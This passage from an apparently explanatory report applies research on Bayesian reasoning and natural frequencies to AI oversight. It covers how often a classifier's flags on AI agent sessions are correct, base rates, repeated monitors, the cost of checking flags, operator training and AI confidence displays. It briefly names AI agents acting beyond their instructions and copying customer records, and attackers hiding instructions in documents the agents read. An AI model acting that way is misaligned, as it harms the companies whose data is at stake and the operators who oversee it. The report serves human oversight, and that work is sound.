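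When misconduct is rare, a better detection rate raises the predictive value only slightly. If the classifier caught all 100 bad sessions, 100 of 2,098 flags would be correct, still under 5%. If it kept its 90% detection rate but flagged only 0.2% of harmless sessions, 90 of 290 flags would be correct, or 31%.

### What people make of such problems

Most experiments on this problem use medical examples. In the best-known one, 1% of women who attend screening at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it, so a woman with a positive test has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 doctors had put that chance between 70% and 80%. He thought they had confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. An operator who reads "90% detection" as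 "90% of flags are right" makes the same mistake.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, rewrote a breast cancer screening problem in natural frequencies. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. Of these 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. To find what share of the women who test positive have cancer, the reader only has to divide 8 by 103 (8 + 95), which gives about 8%. Across 15 such problems, students answered correctly 16% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies.

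The difference has been even larger among doctors. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which doctors estimated the chance that a patient with a positive screening test had colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%. The 24 experienced doctors given probabilities gave answers from 1% to 99%, and only one came close to the right figure. Of another 24 given natural frequencies, 16 got it right.

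Later studies found smaller benefits. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 papers with 9,611 participants. They estimated that 4% of people (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%) solve a basic problem when it is stated in probabilities, and 24% (13% to 40%) when it is stated in natural frequencies. In individual experiments, the share who succeeded with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%. Adding a diagram, such as a tree or a grid, raised both estimates by more than 20 percentage points. By these estimates, probabilities with a diagram work about as well as natural frequencies without one.

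### Why the format helps

Researchers have two main explanations, the first of which is evolutionary. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. A particular symptom appeared in 8 of those 10 and in 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance of disease. She can ignore how common the disease is because those counts already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds are better suited to counts than to percentages, because people and other animals learned about the world through tallies like these for most of their history, and percentages are a recent invention.

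The rival nested-sets account holds that counts help because they make it easy to see how groups overlap. Readers can see that the 90 flagged bad sessions are part of both the 100 bad sessions and the 2,088 flags. If so, any other presentation that shows these subsets clearly should help as much, including one with percentages.

The evidence does not settle the matter. Some experiments keep the subsets but describe one person's "chances", as in "she has 10 chances in 1,000 of having the disease". If visible subsets were all that mattered, this wording should work as well as counts of people. In the few comparisons that McDowell and Jacobs could combine, 19% of participants solved the problem when given chances and 40% when given natural frequencies, which favours the first explanation. But the two versions also ended with different questions, which may have made the natural-frequency version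 easier.

Other findings favour the second explanation. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes a study in which medical students read the answer from a diagram showing all the subsets. They solved 73% of the problems when the diagram contained probabilities and 80% when it contained counts. In another study, more realistic icons made no difference, and pictures helped only when they showed subset relations that the text had left unclear. Fenwick and colleagues think both accounts leave out learning, since people with enough mathematical training can also do well with probabilities.

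Both camps agree that counts are not much better than percentages unless they all come from the same group, as Johnson and Tubau (2015) explain in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. "The classifier flags 90 of 100 bad sessions and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones" uses counts but hides the base rate, because it makes harmless sessions look only ten times as common as bad ones. "Of 100,000 sessions, 100 were bad and 90 of these were flagged; of the 99,900 others, 1,998 were flagged" keeps the base rate. Like Ancker and colleagues, Gigerenzer (2011) attributes contradictory findings on natural frequencies to differing definitions of the term.

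### Objections to natural frequencies

#### The scoring dispute

*Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) challenged a study in which about half of a sample of the general public had answered correctly when given natural frequencies. That study had accepted any answer below 5%, while the right answers were close to 1%. In one problem, 15 of 10,000 unborn children had Down syndrome, and 12 of these 15 tested positive, as did 799 of the others. The share of children with a positive test who had Down syndrome was therefore 12 of 811, but someone who merely repeated the base rate, 15 of 10,000, would also have been marked correct.

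Pighin and colleagues gave the same problems to 160 Americans online. Under the loose scoring, about 60% succeeded when the problems used natural frequencies and about 15% when they used percentages. When only the exact answer counted, the figures were about 2% and 0%. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to repeat the base rate.

The second experiment tested whether this mistake could do harm. Participants read about a more accurate test, for which 15 of 25 positive results were right, so a child who tested positive probably had the condition. Only 20% of those who read natural frequencies put the chance above 50%, compared with 71% of those who read percentages.

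In *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*, McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018) replied that the critique relied on a single task and a crude scoring criterion, and pointed to more than 20 years of research in which natural frequencies had helped. The objection to the scoring is partly justified for the second experiment. The most common mistake with percentages was to subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives nearly 100% instead of the correct 60%. People who did this were on the right side of 50%, but they had not understood the test. More people gave the exact answer with natural frequencies (16%) than with percentages (6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

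But the criticism of the original study seems right. In the meta-analysis, the four groups from that study have success rates of 11% to 35% with natural frequencies, well below the half first reported. The mistake that Pighin and colleagues identified would also matter for AI warnings. An operator who answers "100 of 100,000" when asked about a flagged session has ignored the flag, and may dismiss a warning that should be checked.

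Pighin and colleagues also doubt that counts give patients what they want, because a patient is asking about one child, not 811 cases. This is less of a problem for operators, who handle thousands of flags under one policy and so need to know what share of those flags are correct.

#### People who are good with numbers may benefit more

Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu tested 342 college students in 2009 and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those with high numeracy. In the meta-analysis, natural frequencies raised the success rate from about 4% to 26% among people with low numeracy and from about 15% to 51% among people with high numeracy. The high-numeracy group gained more in percentage points (36 against 22), but the low-numeracy group gained more in relative terms. Few studies measured numeracy, and the interval for the 26% runs from 0% to 97%, so it is too early to say who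 benefits more. It seems clear that many people with low numeracy will still get the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

#### Many people turn the counts back into percentages

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 German university students to write down their calculations. Most were training to be mathematics teachers. When they received a problem in natural frequencies, 49% converted it to probabilities before solving it. Only 18% converted a probability problem to natural frequencies.

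One problem concerned heroin addiction, and the format students calculated with mattered far more there than the format they had been given.

| Format given | Format used to calculate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

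Weber and colleagues suspect that school is the cause. German pupils learn to solve such problems with probabilities, and people tend to stick with a familiar method even when an easier one is available. The students chose their own method, so better students might simply have preferred counts. However, the 42 students with the strongest mathematics training solved far more problems than the rest but used counts about as often.

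#### Why most people still fail

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) starts from the finding that about three quarters of people fail such tasks even with natural frequencies. In the study, 167 medical students and 162 psychology students worked on a problem that used the mammography numbers but described a test for a virus. With natural frequencies, 36% answered correctly. The most common mistake, which made up 22% of the wrong answers, was to report the detection rate, so natural frequencies did not eliminate the confusion that Eddy described. The same students also tried the problem with odds and a likelihood ratio, and 22% answered correctly. About one student in ten succeeded only with the odds, which suggests that no single format suits everyone.

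Software can do the arithmetic and print the result next to an AI system's flag: "Of the last 2,088 flags, 90 were real misconduct." This is safer than giving operators the detection rate and expecting them to work out how likely a flag is to be correct. Operators still need to understand where the number comes from, because it can go out of date, and courses can teach them this.

### When nobody knows the base rate

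A doctor can often look up how common a disease is, but the insurance company may not know how often its agents misbehave, because it only learns about the cases that someone catches. The rate can also change quickly with a new model, a new kind of task, wider access to files, or an attacker who hides instructions in documents that the agents read. If misconduct rose from 1 session in 1,000 to 1 in 20 during such an attack, the chance that a flag was right would rise from 4% to 70%, although the classifier and its flags would look the same.

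It is tempting to work backwards from the number of flags. If the classifier flags a share f of all sessions, then:

base rate = (f − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 2,088 flags in 100,000 sessions, this gives (0.02088 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 0.001, which is correct. But the estimate is reliable only if the company knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. If it believed the rate was 1.9%, it would estimate twice as much misconduct as there was, and if it believed the rate was 2.1%, it would get a negative number.

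The alternative is to calculate the answer for a low, a middle and a high base rate. Take the automatic check in Claude Code, with the detection rate of 83% and the false alarm rate of 0.4% from Anthropic's tests. In a million actions, it would perform as follows:

| Actions beyond instructions | Caught | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
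| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

The table also shows that the base rate matters more than the uncertainty in the detection rate. Because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents going beyond their instructions, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. Across that range, the share of blocks that are correct in the middle row would change only from 15% to 19%. Across the base rates in the table, it changes from 2% to 68%, so a company that wants to interpret its warnings better should focus on estimating the base rate.

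A company can also measure the predictive value directly by checking a random sample of flags. If reviewers examine 200 and find 9 cases of misconduct, the estimate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. The company doesn't need to know the base rate for this, but the result holds only while conditions stay similar, so it should repeat the check whenever the model or task changes. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising misconduct. The check doesn't measure missed cases, which are much harder to find. At a rate of one missed case per 9,800 unflagged sessions, reviewers could read thousands of those sessions without finding one.

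### When the same system warns twice

A second warning would make misconduct much more likely if the two warnings were independent, meaning that within each group, bad sessions and harmless ones, the first flag does not affect the chance of a second. A second classifier with the same error rates would then flag 81 of the 90 bad sessions again, but only 40 of the 1,998 harmless ones. Of the 121 sessions with two flags, 81 would be bad, or 67%.

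People find this calculation very hard. Schulz and colleagues also asked their students about two positive tests in a row, and assumed the tests were independent when working out the correct answer. Only 5% of the students answered correctly with natural frequencies. Odds worked somewhat better, at 11%, because students only have to multiply by the likelihood ratio again. In the AI example, the odds are 45 to 999 after one flag, and multiplying again makes them 2,025 to 999, which is a probability of 67%, as before.

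Hoffrage and colleagues had more success with problems that involved several tests. In four kinds of harder problem, some with two or three tests, natural frequencies raised medical students' success rate by an average of 37 percentage points. The problems gave the number of people with each combination of results, so the students didn't have to calculate it. A company with two monitors can get the same kind of count by recording how many sessions both flagged and how many of those were bad.

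Such a record also avoids the assumption of independence, which is often false for AI systems. If the same classifier reads the same session twice, it will probably make the same mistake twice. For example, a classifier that flags every harmless session in which an agent exports a large file for a legitimate audit will flag those sessions again on a second reading. If the second reading flagged all 2,088 sessions again, the chance of misconduct in a flagged session would still be 4.3%. If it flagged 81 of the bad sessions and half of the harmless ones again, the chance would be 81 in 1,080, or 7.5%, far below the 67% expected if the readings were independent.

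The same applies to flags on different sessions. Thirty flags in thirty nights may all come from one scheduled export, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The operator learns more from a check that uses different information, such as a record of where the data went, which could reveal a leak whether or not the session's text looked suspicious. A second language model that reads the same text adds less, because it may flag the same harmless behaviour as the first.

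### When a flag is worth checking

A 4% chance of misconduct can justify a check if the possible loss is large enough. Under the earlier rule for precautions, a flag is worth checking if its predictive value times the loss that the check would prevent is greater than the cost of the check.

Suppose examining a session takes €20 of a reviewer's time and can prevent a €5,000 loss if the misconduct is real. Checking a flag with a 4.3% chance of being right then prevents an expected loss of 0.043 × €5,000, or about €215, which is more than ten times the cost of the check. For all 2,088 flags, the company would spend about €42,000 to prevent €450,000 in losses. This calculation should include only losses that a check can still prevent. If the records have already left the company and a reviewer could limit the damage by only €400, the check would be worth about €17, less than it costs.

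This rule also makes an unknown base rate easier to handle, because the company only needs to know whether the rate is above a break-even point. With C for the cost of a check and L for the preventable loss, the odds of misconduct at that point are:

break-even odds = [C ÷ (L − C)] × (false alarm rate ÷ detection rate)

Checking a flag breaks even when the odds of misconduct in a session are (20 ÷ 4,980) × (0.02 ÷ 0.9), or about 1 to 11,200. If the company thinks misconduct occurs between once in 1,000 sessions and once in 10,000, it should check every flag, even though the share of flags that are right could be from 0.4% to 4.3%. If the range extended to once in 50,000, the company would need a better estimate before deciding.

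If each wrongly stopped session costs €300 in delayed work, and 95.7% of flags are false alarms, automatically stopping every flagged session would cost an average of about €287 per flag (0.957 × €300) and prevent about €215 in losses. At these costs, the company should let the agent continue and send the session to a reviewer.

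## How to teach people to work out what a warning means

Operators who can calculate a flag's predictive value themselves don't have to rely on a printed figure that may be out of date. Researchers have taught people, mostly medical students, to do this in lessons of less than two hours.

### A one-hour lesson

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour lesson for groups of up to 20 medical students. The lesson's four parts would also suit operators if the examples were changed.

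1. Introduction, 5 minutes. The teacher explains why anyone who acts on test results needs this calculation, ideally with a test that has been in the news. Feufel and colleagues advise teachers to say that the difficulty comes from the way the numbers are presented, and not from a lack of mathematical skill. An insurance company could start with a flag from its own classifier and ask how likely it is to be right.
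2. Conversion, 5 minutes. The teacher turns one test's percentages into counts and writes them into a tree diagram. A second example, with a rarer disease, shows that the same test then has a lower predictive value.
3. Practice, 30 minutes. Groups of four receive the error rates of real tests, blank trees and a calculator. They work out the predictive value of a positive result, and also the share of people with a negative result who are healthy. Operators would use the rates of the monitors they work with, and would also calculate how many unflagged sessions are harmless.
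4. Discussion, 20 minutes. The groups present their answers and discuss what they would tell a patient. They also consider how a doctor's experience helps in estimating how common a disease is among particular patients. Operators could discuss whether to stop a flagged agent, and how to estimate the base rate for an agent that has just gained access to customer records.

The groups spend half the hour practising. *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning* (Büchter, Eichler and colleagues, 2022) recommends teaching two skills besides calculation: judging how the answer changes when one of the rates changes, and explaining the result to someone else. The first is especially useful to operators, who often don't know the base rate. A teacher can have the groups practise it by redoing a tree with ten times as much misconduct.

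### The double tree

Feufel and colleagues used an ordinary tree, which divides the whole group into sick and healthy people and then divides each of these by test result. Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel (2020) point out in *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations* that the people who test positive are on two separate branches, so the tree doesn't show them as one group. A double tree adds a row that brings them together.

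A good example is a problem that Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025) gave law students in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*. Facial-recognition software looks for football fans who are banned from matches. Of all fans, 0.5% are banned. The software raises an alarm for 80% of banned fans and for 1% of the others. How likely is it that a fan who sets off the alarm is banned?

The teacher first chooses a group large enough to give whole numbers. With 10,000 fans there would be 99.5 false alarms, so 20,000 is better. The double tree then has five rows:

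| Row | Counts |
|---|---|
| All fans | 20,000 |
| Banned or not | 100 banned; 19,900 not banned |
| Both together | 80 banned and flagged; 20 banned and missed; 199 not banned but flagged; 19,701 not banned and not flagged |
| Flagged or not | 279 flagged (80 + 199); 19,721 not flagged (20 + 19,701) |
| All fans again | 20,000 |

Lines drawn on paper connect each count to the larger groups it belongs to. One line runs up from the 80 to the 100 banned fans and represents the detection rate, 80 in 100. Another runs down to the 279 flagged fans and represents the predictive value, 80 in 279, or about 29%. Learners can see that the two percentages share a numerator and differ only in the reference class.

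In the course that Steib and colleagues designed, students draw the empty tree, write the given percentages on its lines, fill in the counts, and then do the division.

Binder, Krauss and Wiesner (2020) note in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* that the diagram could confuse learners because two lines cross in its lower half and the total appears twice. They also gave diagrams to 249 university students without training them, and the students did best with a two-by-two table of counts, probably because they knew it from school. Operators who already use such tables could reasonably keep them.

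### Typical wrong answers

Learners' wrong answers often show a teacher what they have misunderstood. In the football problem, the usual mistakes give these results:

| Answer | Calculation | Likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The detection rate | The learner has confused the share of banned fans who are flagged with the share of flagged fans who are banned. |
| 79% | Detection rate minus false alarm rate | The learner knows that false alarms matter, but has not considered how many more fans are not banned. |
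| 36% | 100 ÷ 279 | The learner has the right reference class, but has counted the 20 banned fans whom the software missed. |
| 1.4% | 279 ÷ 20,000 | The learner has worked out how often the alarm goes off. |
| 0.5% | The base rate | The learner has ignored the alarm. |
| 0.4% | 80 ÷ 20,000 | The learner has found the right cases, but has taken them as a share of all fans. |

Binder and colleagues recommend choosing numbers so that each mistake leads to a recognisable answer. The football problem doesn't do this, because a learner who answers "about 80%" could have made either of two mistakes. A base rate of 10%, a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30% work better. With these numbers, the right answer is 21%, and the mistakes in the table give 70%, 40%, 29%, 34%, 10% and 7%.

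Teachers should look at learners' trees as well as their answers, because many wrong answers fit no known pattern. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, asked people to fill in two blanks, "__ out of __", which shows both the cases and the reference class they had in mind. The researchers still could not classify 35% to 58% of the wrong answers, depending on the question and the session.

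Giving the detection rate as the probability that a flag is correct is the mistake most likely to make an operator trust a flag too much. In the study by Steib and colleagues, this mistake declined more among students who had learned to draw a diagram than among those who had learned natural frequencies without one. Students who learned without a diagram showed about the same decline as students who had taken no course.

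### How much people learn

Feufel and colleagues tested 577 fifth-year medical students immediately before and after the lesson. One question used percentages. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. How likely is it that a poisonous mushroom is red? (Of 100 mushrooms, 4 red ones and 4 others are poisonous, so the answer is 50%.) The other was the Berlin Numeracy Test's choir question, which uses counts.

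| Right answers | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages (mushrooms) | 36% | 64% |
| Natural frequencies (choir) | 68% | 89% |

Students did about as well with percentages after the lesson as they had with counts before it. They did best with counts after the lesson, which suggests that a company should both train its operators and print counts next to each flag. But Feufel and colleagues acknowledge that the choir question may be easier than the mushroom question, so the benefit of the counts could be smaller than it looks.

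A more serious problem is that the study had no control group and used the same two questions both times. Feufel and colleagues thought it implausible that seeing two questions once could explain such gains, but later evidence suggests that practice could explain part of them. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori gave 256 British adults problems in natural frequencies over several days. One group solved more problems without any training or feedback. Among its members who had to work out the predictive value of a positive result, the share of right answers rose from 35% to 60% and was still 59% after 8 to 10 days. Groups that received highlighted text or animations, and were told whether each answer was right, had no consistent advantage. None of the groups was taught how to do the calculation, so the result doesn't count against proper lessons, but it shows why a trial of lessons needs a group that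 gets none.

Steib and colleagues included such a group. They randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to one of four computer courses or to none. The courses took 32 minutes on average. All test problems were in percentages, without a diagram, and an answer had to be within half a percentage point of the correct one. The researchers tested the students before the course, straight after it and about eight weeks later. For a student with average school grades in mathematics, their statistical model gives these shares of right answers:

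| Course | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Tree with probabilities, as taught in school | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with natural frequencies | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

The unit square is a square divided into areas proportional to the size of each group. The differences between the three middle courses could be due to chance, but the double-tree course was clearly better than all three. After eight weeks, the double-tree group was 32 percentage points ahead of students who had taken no course, while students who had learned natural frequencies without a diagram were only 9 points ahead.

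Students who took no course improved by 11 points between the first two tests. If practice helped Feufel and colleagues' students as much, the lesson itself would account for about 17 points of their 28-point improvement on the percentage question. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different problems.

Part of the later decline came from forgetting the diagram. Right after the double-tree course, 79% of the students' notes contained a double tree with counts, but eight weeks later only 50% did. For the unit square, which is harder to draw when the base rate is tiny, the share fell from 58% to 22%. Students remembered the school tree better, with 78% still drawing it after eight weeks, but their results also fell. Remembering a diagram is therefore not enough if it doesn't make the answer easy to find. A company could keep blank double trees at the review desk so that operators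 don't have to remember how to draw one.

Earlier success in mathematics also made a difference. The medical students had an average final school grade of 12.7 out of 15 and did much better throughout than the law students, who averaged 9.7. Students with higher grades generally gained more from the courses. Gains were about the same across grades straight after the double-tree course, but eight weeks later the stronger students were again ahead. Weaker students may therefore need a refresher sooner.

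### How long the skill lasts

Several trials have compared teaching people to build natural frequencies with teaching them to put percentages into Bayes' rule. The best known is Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), whose results Fenwick and colleagues summarise in their review. Hardly anyone could solve the problems before training. Afterwards, the group that had learned the formula got about 60% of answers right, while those who had learned to draw grids or trees of counts got 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to about 20%, but the others had kept nearly all their gains.

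When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered money for good results, however, people who had learned the formula were still right about 70% of the time. Interviews showed that some had practised to earn the bonus. People can evidently retain the formula if they have a reason to use it, and an operator who handles flags every day may have one.

Two other early trials favoured counts. In 2002, Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage taught medical students for an hour and tested them two months later. Of those who had learned natural frequencies, 47% solved the problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* (2003), Ruscio taught 113 students either the formula or one of three ways to arrange counts. All groups did equally well at first, but after four weeks the formula group solved fewer problems than the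 others.

More recent results are less clear. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to watch a 15-minute video about either frequency trees or the formula. Both groups scored about 69% before the video and 86% or 87% after it. A month later, the tree group scored 72% and the formula group 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had little room to improve, partly because the questions were multiple-choice, and the formula video also used a table of counts to explain the error rates.

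Among students who had not been taught the subject before, those who had watched the tree video did better after a month, with 75% right against 59%. The formula seemed to work better for students who had studied the subject before and had answered everything correctly at the start. Both results come from small subgroups and could be due to chance, but they suggest it would be sensible for a company to teach the tree to most operators and let those who already use the formula well carry on with it.

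The evidence for teaching people to use counts is good, though the largest advantages over the formula were reported by researchers who developed and promoted natural frequencies. In the Steib trial, natural frequencies without a diagram did no better than a carefully designed course on the ordinary school tree. The case for the double tree is stronger, but it rests mainly on that one trial.

### Transfer to other subjects and to AI warnings

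Transfer means using a skill on problems or in fields other than those in which one learned it. Feufel and colleagues taught with examples about medical tests and then asked about choirs and mushrooms, so students had to transfer the skill. In Kim and colleagues' study, students who had learned from medical examples correctly answered over 70% of questions about defective materials and faulty tax returns a month later, whichever video they had watched. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the videos may not account for all of that accuracy.

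Steib and colleagues also gave each student problems from the other field. Eight weeks after the course, law students had to interpret a pregnancy test, while medical students got a problem about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Both groups did about as well on these problems as on those from their own field. The courses had not explained how to work out how likely a negative result was to be right, but students could do this too, so they had probably learned more than a fixed procedure.

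Three of the problems in this trial involved software that raises an alarm, and they have the same structure as a flag on an AI agent:

| Software | Base rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition of banned fans | 0.5% | 80% | 1% | 29% |
| COMPAS | 42% | 70% | 10% | 84% |
| Plagiarism software | 5% | 23% | 2% | 38% |

COMPAS and the facial recognition software would also make good exercises for operators. COMPAS has a lower detection rate and a much higher false alarm rate, yet its alarms are far more often right, because reoffending is common and banned fans are rare.

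The skill can also extend to several warnings in a row. Fenwick and colleagues report that Hoffrage's team taught students to use natural frequencies on problems with one test, and that the students then solved 73% to 81% of harder problems, including some with more than one test. This suggests that a course that starts with a single monitor can still prepare operators for two.

None of these trials measured decisions on live AI warnings under time pressure. Feufel, Steib and Kim all let students work at their own pace on written problems that supplied every rate they needed. A real warning may arrive while an agent is copying customer records, with no base rate on the screen and no reminder that the operator needs to calculate anything. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a 2021 study, provides the nearest evidence on speed. Medical students solved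 problems faster and more accurately with frequency trees, which were already complete, so the students didn't spend time drawing them. Operators could likewise fill in a double tree for each monitor in advance and agree which flags to check, so they don't have to calculate while an agent is waiting.

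## How people use the confidence shown with an AI answer

An operator who sees "87% confident" beside an AI system's answer may never have been taught what the number means. The score can still help if it leads the operator to accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones. Researchers call accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct AI advice under-reliance. An experiment has to measure both, because a display that only makes people more trusting will lead them to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect.

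### Four displays of the same confidence

Cao and colleagues ran the most direct test of frequencies as a way to show AI confidence. They asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 skin photographs. Three showed melanoma, a skin cancer, and 12 showed harmless moles. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict, which was right for 12 of the 15 images, and could change their answer.

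The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The first showed only the verdict. The second added the program's raw confidence as a percentage, such as 82%. The third showed the recalibrated percentage, which was 72% for the same image, and the fourth expressed the recalibrated score as frequencies.

When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher. With the other displays, the AI's confidence had no detectable effect on switching. But participants who saw frequencies were no better at resisting wrong advice. The table covers cases where the AI was wrong and the participant initially disagreed with it.

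| Display | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Recalibrated frequencies | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences between these rows could easily be due to chance. The 57% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 76%, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. The statistical evidence for a link between confidence and switching is much stronger, but it comes from the decisions of only about a dozen people.

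Frequencies may also have made people less sure of mistakes they shared with the AI. When a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, participants who saw only the verdict raised their confidence by an average of 13 points out of 100, while those who saw frequencies lowered theirs by 2.5. Participants who saw frequencies did not feel they understood the score any better than those who saw a percentage.

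### How to turn a confidence score into a frequency

The frequency display converted a score of 72% into two counts. Participants read that, of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign and be right about 51 of those. This conversion is wrong, but it is an easy mistake to make.

Suppose the program gives each of 100 images a 72% chance of being benign. If the score is calibrated, 72 of them are benign. The program calls an image benign whenever that is the more likely option, so it calls all 100 benign. The display should therefore have read: "Of 100 images with this score, the AI calls all 100 benign, and 72 of them are benign."

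In their appendix, Cao and colleagues also start with images that share one score, but they assume that the program calls 72 of them benign and 28 cancerous, as if it chose each verdict at random. They then apply the 72% again to the 72 images called benign, which gives 0.72 × 0.72 × 100, or 51.8.

| 100 images with a 72% score | Called benign | Benign among those | Right verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
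| Display in the experiment | 72 | 51 | about 60 |
| Correct version | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Readers who divide 51 by 72 get 71%, which is almost the right probability, but those who compare the 51 with the 100 samples will think the AI is hardly better than a coin toss.

The mistake may also have affected the experiment's main result. The display squares the score, which exaggerates differences in confidence. A score of 95% produces a second number of 90, while a score of 60% produces 36. People may have responded to the AI's confidence because it seemed to vary more, rather than because they saw frequencies. Repeating the experiment with the correct wording could show which explanation is right.

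If past answers confirm the score, the insurance company can correctly restate "87% confident" as "Of 100 answers with this score, 87 are right and 13 are wrong." A writer can check any such sentence by making sure the number of right answers per 100 equals the score. The operator doesn't need to add a base rate, because a calibrated score is already the share of answers that are right, much as a predictive value is the share of flags that are right.

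### When the score points the wrong way

A confidence score can also mislead people who understand it, if it is high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for 10 puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low.

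The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 8 puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the 7 puzzles where the label was misleading.

Misleading labels caused both kinds of error. People often gave up a right answer for a wrong one that came with high confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, they rejected it far more often than they accepted it. Yet they hardly noticed that the labels were misleading. They rated the advice's usefulness at 2.1 out of 4 when the label misled them and 2.2 when it did not. The level of confidence affected these ratings more, with 2.5 for high confidence and 1.9 for low.

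Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but even a calibrated system will produce some misleading labels. If it gives 80% confidence to 100 answers, 20 of them will be wrong. The two groups of puzzles differed in how well the labels distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. A company that only recalibrates its system should therefore not expect a 20-point gain.

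The confidence of real language models separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts its AUROC at 70% to 85% for most realistic factual questions, where 50% is chance. In the paper's example, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut that rate to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it would lose at least 38 of the 75 right ones to remove most of the 25 wrong ones. An operator who manually checks every answer below some confidence score faces the same trade-off and will spend much of the time confirming right answers.

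### Percentages, labels and phrases

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence. Each of the 5,151 American participants saw one screenshot of an answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Some answers came with a label for high or low confidence, others with a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". The rest had only links to sources or no indicator. The researchers varied the confidence shown independently of whether the answer was right.

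In Warren and colleagues' study, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a 1-to-5 scale. Even when the confidence shown was low (30% for some participants), people rated the answers well above the midpoint. Showing confidence as a label or a percentage made no clear difference to these ratings. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label, but the difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The researchers asked for opinions about a single answer and did not measure decisions, so their results can't show which format would help an operator most.

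Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the numbers had so little influence. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. This is the same reference-class problem as in the rain forecast. A label like "87 of 100 answers with this score are right" would rule out most of these readings.

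Participants' trust fell especially sharply when they learned that an answer given with high confidence was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable. In the puzzle experiment, however, people rejected right answers that came with low confidence. A system that understates its confidence would avoid some anger over confident mistakes, but its users would probably reject more good advice.

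### Doubt expressed in words

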